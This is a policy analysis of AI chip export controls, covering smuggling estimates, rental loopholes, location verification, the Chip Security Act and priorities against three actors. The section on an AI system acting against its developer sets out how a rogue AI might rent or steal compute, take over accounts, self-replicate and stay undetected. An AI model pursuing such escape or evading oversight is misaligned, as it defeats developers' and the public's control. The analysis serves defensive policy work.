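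Smuggling may have slowed in 2026 because prosecutors broke up several large schemes, or sped up because Beijing's limits on H200 imports gave buyers a reason to turn to smuggled chips. Grunewald forecast only about 121,000 H100e for 2026 from smuggling and from Ascends made abroad through proxies combined. Adding that to Epoch AI's median gives about 780,000 H100e by the end of the year. If smugglers instead kept up the pace that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the total would be about 1.1 million.

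The trade has not stopped. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October, of servers declared as electric components. Malaysian customs seized about $25 million of servers in June and October combined. If smuggling accounts for the whole Malaysian trade gap and continued at the same rate, the two seizures amounted to less than 2% of a year's shipments.

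For December 2026, an assessor could reasonably use 0.8 to 1.1 million H100e as the central range for smuggled chips, then check whether the conclusions still hold at 0.3 million and 1.8 million.

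## Testing whether the gaps leave an unauthorized actor enough computing power

The denial test compares the computing power an actor needs with the uncovered capacity that actor can reach. Without this comparison, even a perfect count of smuggled chips would not show whether the controls stop anyone. The need and the reachable capacity both differ enormously between a Chinese AI company, a criminal group and an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

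### A barred developer

One case is a large Chinese company that wants to keep up with the leading American laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Chinese companies together had about 660,000 smuggled H100e at that time and rented another 0.67 to 1.03 million. Smuggling and renting therefore supplied 1.3 to 1.7 million H100e, or 76% to 97% of the central estimate for OpenAI alone.

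No single company had all of that. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, one of the largest known blocks, equaled about 5% of OpenAI's fleet. But a barred developer also has chips it bought legally or that Huawei made. ChinaTalk's total from all sources was 2.8 million H100e. If one company controlled a quarter of this, a generous assumption, it would have had 700,000 H100e, or 40% of OpenAI's fleet.

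The shortfall can be expressed as a delay by finding when OpenAI had the same amount of computing power. OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Assuming a steady growth rate, it passed 700,000 in May 2025, so the barred company was about seven months behind. If the November 2026 rental rule had been in force and had removed every offshore rental, a quarter of the remaining 1.8 million H100e would have left the company with 450,000. OpenAI passed that size in early February 2025, so perfect enforcement would have added about four months to the delay.

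The delay has probably grown since. Epoch AI cites forecasts that imply OpenAI's computing power will grow roughly fourfold in 2026, to about 7 million H100e. China now has about 2.2 million. Adding 1 million for rentals, assuming they haven't grown, gives 3.2 million, a quarter of which is 800,000. OpenAI had that much computing power in mid-2025, about a year and a half ago.

A delay in getting chips, however, does not necessarily delay models by the same amount. If ByteDance's chips in Malaysia ran at 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, they could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 32 days. OpenAI needs far more computing power because it runs many experiments and serves about a billion users. In 2025 it used roughly half its computing power to serve users and half for research and development. In 2024 most of its research and development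 computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company that has fewer users, or that learns from other laboratories' published methods, can manage with less. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality.

Smuggled chips also cost more than legally bought ones. According to Epoch AI, restricted chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two of the cases it lists, hardware worth about $50 million had a resale value of $103 million, and hardware worth about $180 million had a resale value of $230 million. At the Aolani project's cost of $27,000 per H100e, 100,000 H100e would cost $2.7 billion, or $4.1 billion to $5.4 billion if smuggled. A state-backed company could pay this, but it would get fewer chips for its money.

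The controls therefore delay this company and limit how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve, but they don't keep it from getting an advanced model.

### A private group with money

A criminal group with no connection to China can skip the smugglers and rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for an H100 in mid-October: $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, and a median of $3.53 in 36 advertisements from 34 providers. A month has about 730 hours, so the costs are:

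| H100s rented for a month | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.53 an hour | Total TPP | Who would notice under existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | $258,000 | 1.6 million | Nobody |
| 1,000 | $2.0 million | $2.6 million | 15.8 million | Nobody; the provider looks for a Chinese parent and finds none |
| 10,000 | $20 million | $26 million | 158 million | The European Commission, but only if the group trains one model for the whole month and puts it on the EU market |

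The two larger rentals exceed the 12 million TPP threshold in § 744.24, but the rule's headquarters test doesn't cover this group. This follows from the rule's purpose, which according to the Bureau of Industry and Security is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A criminal group in Lisbon was never subject to those restrictions.

The European entry in the table is borderline. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s take about 29 days to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. A group that stopped after four weeks, or that only ran a model someone else had trained, would have nothing to report, and a criminal group that passed the threshold would be unlikely to report itself.

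Banks and providers might still become suspicious. A bank may question a $2 million payment from a company with no revenue, and a provider may refuse a customer without a credit history. Providers in India also have to record who owns each customer. These checks could catch a careless group, but they exist to prevent money laundering, bad debts and cyberattacks, and nobody has to ask what the chips are for.

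In 2026 the market has been a bigger obstacle. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that providers had sold all their on-demand capacity and that customers were keeping what they had. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The B200's price was still rising in late November, when it reached $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is about $3.76 per H100e, so renting newer chips would not have saved the group any money.

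A shortage also favors customers who can commit to longer terms and prepay. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* bases its contract prices on a 25% prepayment for terms of three months or more. At the March price, renting 1,000 H100s for a year would cost $20.6 million, with about $5.1 million due at the start. The prepayment makes it harder for a new shell company to rent chips, but only while the shortage lasts.

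How much computing power the group needs depends on what it plans to do. The harmful campaigns simulated in *Small models, big threats* needed fewer than ten V100s, and ten V100s equal about 1.3 H100e. Neither prices nor prepayment would stop a group that needed so little. Renting 100,000 H100s would cost $200 million a month, and very few providers could supply that many to any customer.

### An AI system acting against its developer's wishes

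Nobody knows how much hardware a rogue AI would need, so the test has to start from assumptions:

- **Low: 10 H100e.** The system runs on one chip per copy and keeps ten copies going. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* makes one chip per copy plausible, because *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes experiments with a capable agent whose language model ran on a single GPU.
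- **High: 870,000 H100e.** The system tries to improve itself as fast as a leading laboratory improves its models, and so needs as much computing power as OpenAI used for research and development at the end of 2025, about half its fleet.

A frontier model that only has to keep running falls between the two. Suppose it has 10 trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The weights take up 10,000 gigabytes, which fills 125 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. With some room for the model's working data, one copy might need 160 chips, or twenty ordinary servers. These figures are also assumptions, and a smaller or more compressed model would need fewer chips.

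At $2.74 an hour, the low case costs about $20,000 a month, one copy of the frontier model costs $320,000, and the high case costs $1.7 billion. An AI system would have to earn or steal this money. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, notes that many of the most dangerous ways for an AI agent to persist require it to acquire computing power and therefore money. The benchmark omits this step because financial access and purchasing are hard to simulate.

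Other tests cover parts of the process. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists tasks in which a model tries to open a cloud account and to pass a simple identity check with fabricated documents. Success at these tasks would be stronger evidence about providers that run only automated checks than about providers that call new customers or meet them in person.

Besides renting chips, a rogue AI might use a stolen account or a machine it had broken into. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* reported that models could not reliably deploy working copies of themselves. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* had shown models copying themselves to other machines in tests.

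Country coverage does not help when an unauthorized actor takes over a legitimate account. Suppose a hospital in a well-regulated country rents eight H100s, and an AI system takes over the account. The chips arrived with every required license, the hospital passed its identity check, and any report the provider filed is still accurate. An assessor who counts chips by country would list these eight as covered, but the AI system can use them until the hospital or the provider notices. Whether they notice depends on computer security and monitoring rather than on where the chips are.

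The same is true inside the AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which the evaluation group examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evaluators had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how the companies use them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge.

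80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* states the finding more strongly than METR does. It says that models now have the means, motive and opportunity, and might use them to acquire more computing power. METR's own summary includes the word "plausibly", which an assessor should keep. Even if a deployment can start, it may be easy to stop once somebody looks for it.

Even a small share of a developer's chips would give a rogue AI a lot of computing power. One thousandth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1,700 H100e, enough to run ten copies of the frontier model described above. The developer, as a lawful customer, could find the rogue deployment only by monitoring what its own chips were doing.

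### The results side by side

For the private group and the rogue AI, the test requires an estimate of how much of the rental market they could reach. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five hyperscalers and Chinese companies had about 4.6 million H100e. If an actor with a convincing false identity could rent 1% of that, it would have 46,000 H100e. The 1% is invented, and the total excludes the hyperscalers, which also rent chips to strangers.

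| Actor and aim | Need (H100e) | Reachable uncovered capacity (H100e) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred developer: one large training run | 100,000 (assumed) | About 800,000 while offshore rentals continue | Controls fail |
| Barred developer: match OpenAI's fleet | About 7 million | About 800,000 | Controls hold |
| Private group: campaigns with small models | About 1 | 46,000 | Controls fail |
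| Private group: a larger project | 10,000 | 46,000 | Controls fail, though price and shortage may stop the group |
| Rogue AI: low assumption | 10 | 46,000, plus stolen access | Controls fail |
| Rogue AI: high assumption | 870,000 | 46,000, plus stolen access | Controls hold, unless it can use much of a large developer's fleet |

Most of these results would stay the same even if the estimates were far off. If the private group could reach only 0.1% of the smaller owners' chips, it would have 4,600 H100e. The controls would then stop the 10,000-chip project but not the campaigns with small models. The controls would also fail in the low case for the rogue AI, even if it could reach only one server in 100,000.

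The first result for the barred developer is more sensitive to the assumptions. If the company controlled 3% of the Chinese total instead of a quarter, it would have about 96,000 H100e, just short of the assumed need. It could still complete the same training run, but the run would take a little longer.

### Why 99.9% coverage can fail

At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100e. If the controls had covered 99.9% of them, the uncovered capacity would have been:

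20,000,000 × 0.001 = 20,000 H100e

Renting all 20,000 H100e would cost about $40 million a month. They would be enough for twenty criminal groups with 1,000 H100e each, or for 125 copies of the frontier model, but they would have been just over 1% of the fleet that a company trying to match OpenAI needed. The controls would have worked very well against that company and failed against the other two actors, even though the percentage was the same.

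If coverage stays at a constant percentage, the gap also grows as the world's stock grows. If the stock grew 3.3-fold in a year, the amount left uncovered at 99.9% coverage would rise from 20,000 to 66,000 H100e. Officials would have to raise coverage to about 99.97% to keep the gap at 20,000. To leave fewer than 1,000 uncovered out of 40 million, they would need more than 99.9975%. No public count is precise enough to support such a claim, since estimates of the world's current total differ by 9 million H100e.

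The 20,000 might be less useful to an unauthorized actor than the total suggests if they were scattered among hundreds of owners who refused to rent them out, or one careless cloud company might have them all. An assessor therefore learns more by estimating the largest block that one actor could rent than by making the total more precise.

### Does the least regulated country set the limit?

People can use chips over a network from almost anywhere. If one country has enough chips for rent and its providers don't ask who is renting them, an unauthorized actor can rent them there, however strict the rules are elsewhere. Protection would then depend on the rules in the least regulated country.

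Several writers have made versions of this argument. When the United States proposed customer checks for its cloud companies in 2024, a critic quoted in ITPro predicted that customers would move to foreign clouds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* is more pessimistic about AI systems and argues that shutting down servers would stop working once an AI could replicate reliably. The survey cites METR's 2024 work for the idea that replication differs from other dangerous capabilities because it would let AI systems operate beyond human control and oversight.

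The country with the weakest controls could also attract business by keeping them weak. A government that wants data centers may see strict customer checks as a drawback, and a provider that asks few questions may win customers who want privacy for legal reasons. The country would then have more chips each year, and the gap would grow even without smuggling.

Which country is the weakest depends on who is renting. For a Chinese company, it may be the United States, since § 744.24 doesn't appear to cover chips located there. Tan's warning about Chinese companies moving to American clouds likewise treats the United States as the weakest country because of a gap in its own rules. For a rogue AI using a stolen account, the weakest place is wherever the account's owner is slowest to notice the theft.

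Supporters of compute controls answer that an actor needs more than one lax country. Lennart Heim, who with Sastry and other colleagues wrote the case for governing compute, accepts that chips are far more widespread than uranium. But in the interview *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, he explains why limiting access to supercomputers may be the best chance of keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. Lawfare adds that governments can detect computing on this scale.

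Visibility protects against large purchases, but the private group needs far less computing power than outsiders would notice. Epoch AI's census of data centers often misses sites under 100 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a site just below that size could hold about 71,000 of them. A tenant with 10,000 H100s in a larger building would be invisible from outside, however good the satellite images were. The provider would still see the account, the payments and the electricity use, so detection at this scale depends on whether the provider has any reason to investigate.

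Another reply, that the gaps are small, expensive and slow to use, applies mainly to companies competing with OpenAI, whose computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. The premium on smuggled chips and the months of delay matter much less to a group with a fixed task. A group that needs 100 H100s for a fraud campaign can wait for them and rent them at the same price as any honest customer.

Concentrated ownership is a better answer to the weakest-country argument because it doesn't depend on every government. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Each can apply one customer policy in all its data centers and close an account in Johor as quickly as one in Virginia. If they all checked who their customers really were, someone trying to hide would gain much less from using data centers in a lax country.

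That would still leave the 4.6 million H100e held by the smaller owners outside China. A rogue AI in the high case would need 19% of those chips, and the owners could hardly overlook a customer of that size. The group that wants 1,000 H100e would need only about 0.02% of them, which it could get from a single careless provider, even in a country with good laws.

The barred developer's result depends on whether the computing power it needs keeps rising. If a competitive model requires four times as much each year and the company's supply grows slowly, its delay grows from months to years, and eventually it can no longer compete. If better methods reduce the requirement faster than the frontier advances, the chips it already has may be enough. The country with the weakest controls matters less to this company than to the other actors, because the company needs hundreds of thousands of H100e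 and few places outside China and the United States could supply them.

For the private group, the weakest-country argument depends on whether providers investigate customers who have no connection to a restricted country. At present, the law mostly gives providers no reason to do so. The argument is therefore largely right about this group, up to perhaps thousands of H100e, although "weakest provider" would describe the problem better than "weakest country".

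Whether the rogue AI gets enough computing power depends on how much hardware one copy needs and how long it can run before somebody notices. A larger operation needs more accounts, which makes it easier to notice. Suppose an operation has 20 accounts, each with an independent 5% chance of being closed in any month (these numbers are invented). It would have a 64% chance of losing at least one account in the first month (1 − 0.95^20). But after a year, about 54% of the original accounts would still be open (0.95^12), and the AI might have replaced the others. If investigators could trace one account to the rest through shared payments or network traffic, the first discovery might end the whole operation.

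## Choosing which gaps to close

Tracing one hidden account to the others would mean comparing customer records from several providers, which no chip rule requires. Requiring it is one of many possible additions to the controls, most of which would affect only one or two of the three actors.

| Measure | Gap it narrows | Actor most affected | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More countries on the US license list | Local purchases without review | Barred developer | Delays for honest buyers | Brokers move to an unlisted country |
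| Rules that bind companies wherever they operate | Host countries with few rules | All three, when they rent | Lost business, disputes with hosts | Customers switch to smaller clouds |
| KYC for all large rentals | Renters with no Chinese parent | Private group | A check on every large customer | Front companies, stolen accounts |
| Location checks | New chips moving into China | Barred developer | Software, servers and foreign distrust | The chip stays put and the wrong customer rents it |
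| Chip register | Resales and chips of unknown age | Barred developer; private group if it buys | A filing for every sale | False entries, older chips missing |
| More inspectors | Rules that nobody enforces | Barred developer | Salaries | Sites get a warning first |
| Agreements between governments | Chips beyond US reach | Private group and rogue AI | Sharing sensitive records | One side cheats |

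### Checking renters everywhere

The five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, so a US rule on how they check customers would apply in Johor and Frankfurt without any new local law. The House Select Committee on China wants BIS to require licenses for cloud access, partly through restrictions on providers located in the United States. That would close the gap for Chinese companies renting in Virginia, but a criminal group with no Chinese parent could still rent there.

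A general KYC duty would cover that group. Its relative cost depends on the smallest order it applies to. Suppose a thorough check, with proof of ownership and a video call, costs a provider $2,000 (an invented figure). Renting 100 H100s for a month costs about $200,000, so the check adds 1%. For eight H100s it adds 12.5%, which a small customer would notice. A duty that starts at 100 H100s would therefore add little to the cost, but it would miss the campaigns that need only a few chips.

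Nvidia already runs a private version of this. It reportedly requires neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out GPUs, to hand over lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). These lists could reveal when a customer is renting from many providers, which no single provider can see. If a Chinese company rented 757 H100s from each of 27 neoclouds, Nvidia would find its name on all 27 lists, unless the company used a different name with each provider.

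Nvidia also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Under that condition, a provider with 10,000 H100s that charged everyone the same price could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the US license threshold.

### How a chip's reply limits its distance

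In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time taken limits how far away it can be. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

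Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 3 milliseconds from a chip that is supposed to be in Johor. Over optical fiber, the chip can be at most 300 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Some links carry signals faster, at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, which would raise the limit to 450 kilometers, still far short of China.

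Slow equipment can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer if the chip itself replies. A reply after 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometers of the server, a range that includes both Johor and Hainan, so the method needs trusted servers fairly near the data centers. A smuggler's best attack is to extract the chip's secret key and have a machine in Johor answer for the chip in Shanghai.

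Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Parts of Johor are closer than that to Singapore, so the test might not show whether a chip is in Malaysia or Singapore, but it could easily show that the chip isn't in Shanghai.

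The check also can't show who is using the chip. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would have passed it every day. A chip that its owner keeps offline doesn't reply, which is suspicious, but broken chips don't reply either. At the permanent failure rates of 3.5% to 9% a year, 3,500 to 9,000 of every 100,000 honestly owned chips would stop replying within a year.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal also reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose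 approval they needed, gave it on December 3. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not by December 4.

According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Timed replies would satisfy this requirement, but so would periodic audits at the buyer's site, and Rehman objects that the text doesn't require the audits to be random or at short notice. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case supports this objection.

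The deadline matters because the world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly. If the act passed this month and Commerce took the full year, 3.3-fold growth would raise that stock from 36–45 million H100e to roughly 119–149 million before the requirement began. Chips already abroad would not be covered until someone moved them. The May 2025 version of the act allowed only 180 days.

Nvidia has begun tracking chip locations before the law requires it, using Fleet Intelligence, a free tool it introduced in 2025. The tool estimates chips' locations from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 GPUs. If they were all B200s, that would be about 253,000 H100e, or less than 1% of the world's stock. On November 30 Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for neoclouds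 outside the United States, but it gave no start date. Voltgrid News notes that the signed reports the tool relies on work only on Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, so the requirement may do little to track older H100s.

### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Developers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s (Dorsey, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026). This makes "infeasible" hard to defend, but it doesn't show that the checks would withstand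 an attack by a well-funded smuggler.

Nvidia objects on security grounds, saying it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the act explicitly forbids these things. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. Officials couldn't use the act to demand such a mechanism, but a company could still build one.

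The privacy objection depends on what the government collects. A timed reply reveals little more than a data center's rough location. The act would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip, and foreign governments could reasonably see that as an American map of their computing capacity. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American tracking proposals. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors.

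### Registers and inspectors

The optional record in the act would amount to a chip register. Grunewald and Fist proposed something similar in 2025, a duty to notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership. They think BIS could introduce it under its existing powers. Inspectors could then look up any chip by its serial number. But smugglers can move stickers between servers, so the register would be much more reliable if it also recorded the chip's internal key.

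Enforcing the controls still requires people to visit the sites. BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, including about $55 million for export enforcement. The White House had asked for $313 million. The company at the center of the Super Micro case allegedly bought servers worth 45 times the enforcement budget. Grunewald and Fist estimate that three other reported smuggling cases probably earned the smugglers about $140 million in profit.

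Coverage was thin, most clearly in Southeast Asia and Australasia, which shared a single officer. The number of AI data centers that BIS officers inspect each year does not seem to be public, and an assessor should ask for it before counting a license condition as enforced. More officers would cost little compared with the value of the trade. If posting one abroad cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), twenty would take about a sixth of the increase the White House requested.

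Inspectors also don't need to test every server. If 10% of the 2,107 servers in the Super Micro audit had been dummies, switching on 20 at random would have had an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of exposing at least one. If all of them were dummies, as prosecutors allege, switching on any one would have been enough.

Rewarding informants may be even cheaper. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower program for chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The bill still needed to pass the House. Grunewald and Fist suggest copying the whistleblower program for securities fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalty. On a $200 million penalty, an informant would receive $20 million to $60 million, which would give someone like a warehouse manager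 a strong incentive to report smuggling. Tips can also come without a reward, as in Singapore's Aperia case, which began with an anonymous one.

### Did tighter rules move the chips elsewhere?

There is good evidence that Chinese buyers went elsewhere after October 2023. The alleged Super Micro scheme began that month, and Alibaba and ByteDance later trained models in Southeast Asia. The evidence that the rules moved data centers in general is much weaker. Malaysia's data center boom also owes a lot to cheap land and power, and to Singapore's restrictions on new sites. The Gulf is a counterexample, because companies announced gigawatts of new capacity there after the license requirement began.

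The November 2026 rule is less than three weeks old. Nvidia has reportedly halted server shipments in response, but no trade figures yet show purchases moving to another country. Canceled projects in Southeast Asia, Chinese companies moving to American clouds, and brokers turning to the Philippines are all still predictions. Ang found governments and operators still studying the rule, and the Asia-Pacific head of Digital Realty pointed out that it was only interim.

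An assessor can test for displacement once the customs data arrive. Malaysia imported about $1.6 billion of GPUs a month in early 2025. Suppose, hypothetically, that this falls to $0.4 billion while monthly imports into unlisted neighbors rise by $0.6 billion more than the worldwide trend predicts. About half of the lost $1.2 billion would then seem to have moved to those neighbors. The Nvidia halt would distort this comparison, so it would have to end first.

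The evidence is mixed on whether US controls push buyers toward Chinese chips. Chinese companies use more of them partly because of the controls and partly because Beijing pushes them to. Malaysia and Egypt are considering Huawei's chips but have not announced a purchase. The Center for AI Safety warns that broad restrictions would increase demand for Chinese alternatives, which is plausible but still a prediction. Huawei can't currently meet demand in China, so a country that gave up on Nvidia might wait a long time for its Ascend chips.

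### Near-universal or narrow rules

The argument for near-universal coverage is that if controls apply to only a few countries, smugglers can avoid them by registering a company elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule was the broadest attempt so far, and no one knows how well it would have worked.

Reviewing every sale might take relatively few staff. Countries other than the United States and China have 6.5 to 8 million H100e, of which about 70%, or 4.6 to 5.6 million, probably arrived in the past year. If the average order were 1,000 H100e and each review took 40 hours (both figures are invented), reviewing a year's orders would take roughly 100 to 125 full-time officials, whom BIS would have to hire. The loss of goodwill would be a bigger problem than the hiring, because every German or Indian company would need permission from Washington to buy servers.

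Rules that target only a few countries annoy fewer governments but offend those they single out. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the November rule gives no country-by-country evidence for its choices. In Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, worries about "vilifying an entire region" and says that customers who had already passed checks now face more. He says he would gladly adopt the tracking tool if it helped customers get approved, so some companies might accept more monitoring in return for fewer delays.

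In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of smuggling, as The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* recalls, but on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to senators that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The company now supports writing the remote-access rules into law, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), and wants Congress to decide which chips can go to countries of concern and how many. It still wants to compete in every approved region, so it probably doesn't support a worldwide license requirement.

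A better compromise is to make reporting nearly universal and keep licensing narrow. If sellers notified BIS of every large delivery, officials could see a surge of orders in the Philippines within weeks, and buyers in Frankfurt would have to fill out a form but not wait for a license. The monthly reports for American buyers in the five listed countries could serve as a model. Reporting wouldn't stop a first shipment, but it could shorten delays like the 16 months the United States took to follow Malaysia's own permit rule.

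### What an agreement with China would need

Governments that already cooperate could start without a treaty by sharing evidence, such as the information Singapore and Malaysia have asked Washington for.

The gap in China is harder to close, and Beijing has denounced the US chip bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The US and Chinese governments might still accept a limited agreement against criminal groups and escaped AI systems. It would need customer checks for large rentals, a contact point for urgent warnings, and a promise to close suspicious accounts quickly. Each side would mostly want to keep these promises for its own protection, so light verification might be enough. The two governments could send test customers with false papers to providers in their own countries and exchange the results.

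An agreement to limit how many chips a company may use, or how large a model it may train, would be very different, because each side could gain by cheating. Verifying it would require a list of sites, a register of chips, and short-notice inspections. Current practice falls far short of this. American officials who want to check chipmaking equipment in China need advance permission, can wait weeks or months, and then travel under escort, according to a congressional letter that the House committee quotes.

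Inspectors couldn't rely on building size either, because a customer with 1,000 H100e would use only about 2 megawatts at the Horinger site's ratio of 480 H100e per megawatt. To get smuggled chips onto the register, the US government might have to offer their owners an amnesty, which would be very unpopular in Congress.

### Priorities for each actor

For the barred developer, the rental rule should come first. Chinese companies rent perhaps 0.7 to 1 million H100e, and the United States could act on most of that now. Location checks would work more slowly. Stopping half of the smuggling at its 2025 pace would keep about 240,000 H100e a year out of China. The order would therefore be to enforce the rental rule and extend it to data centers in the United States, then hire inspectors, then add location checks and a register. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory also matter, because they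 limit what China can make for itself.

Against the private group, customer checks are by far the highest priority. They should begin at around 100 H100s and apply to customers of every nationality. A register of resales comes second, since a group that failed the checks could buy used chips instead. Adding countries to the license list would make it harder for the group to buy chips, but it could still rent them.

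The first priority against a rogue AI is for its developer to monitor what its own chips are doing and for cloud companies to notice stolen accounts quickly. Neither is on the list of measures. Next come customer checks that involve a person as well as a form, and a way for providers to compare suspicious accounts. Foster plans a bill that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs, but it wouldn't keep a rogue AI off its developer's chips or out of a stolen account, because the developer and the account's owner would both have licenses.

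Of the measures here, only customer checks by the large cloud companies, in every country where they operate, would directly hinder all three actors. Those checks would be more effective if investigators could follow up a suspicious rental without first finding a Chinese connection. Congress is instead about to act mainly on smuggling and sales to China, which will help against the barred developer but do almost nothing about the other two.
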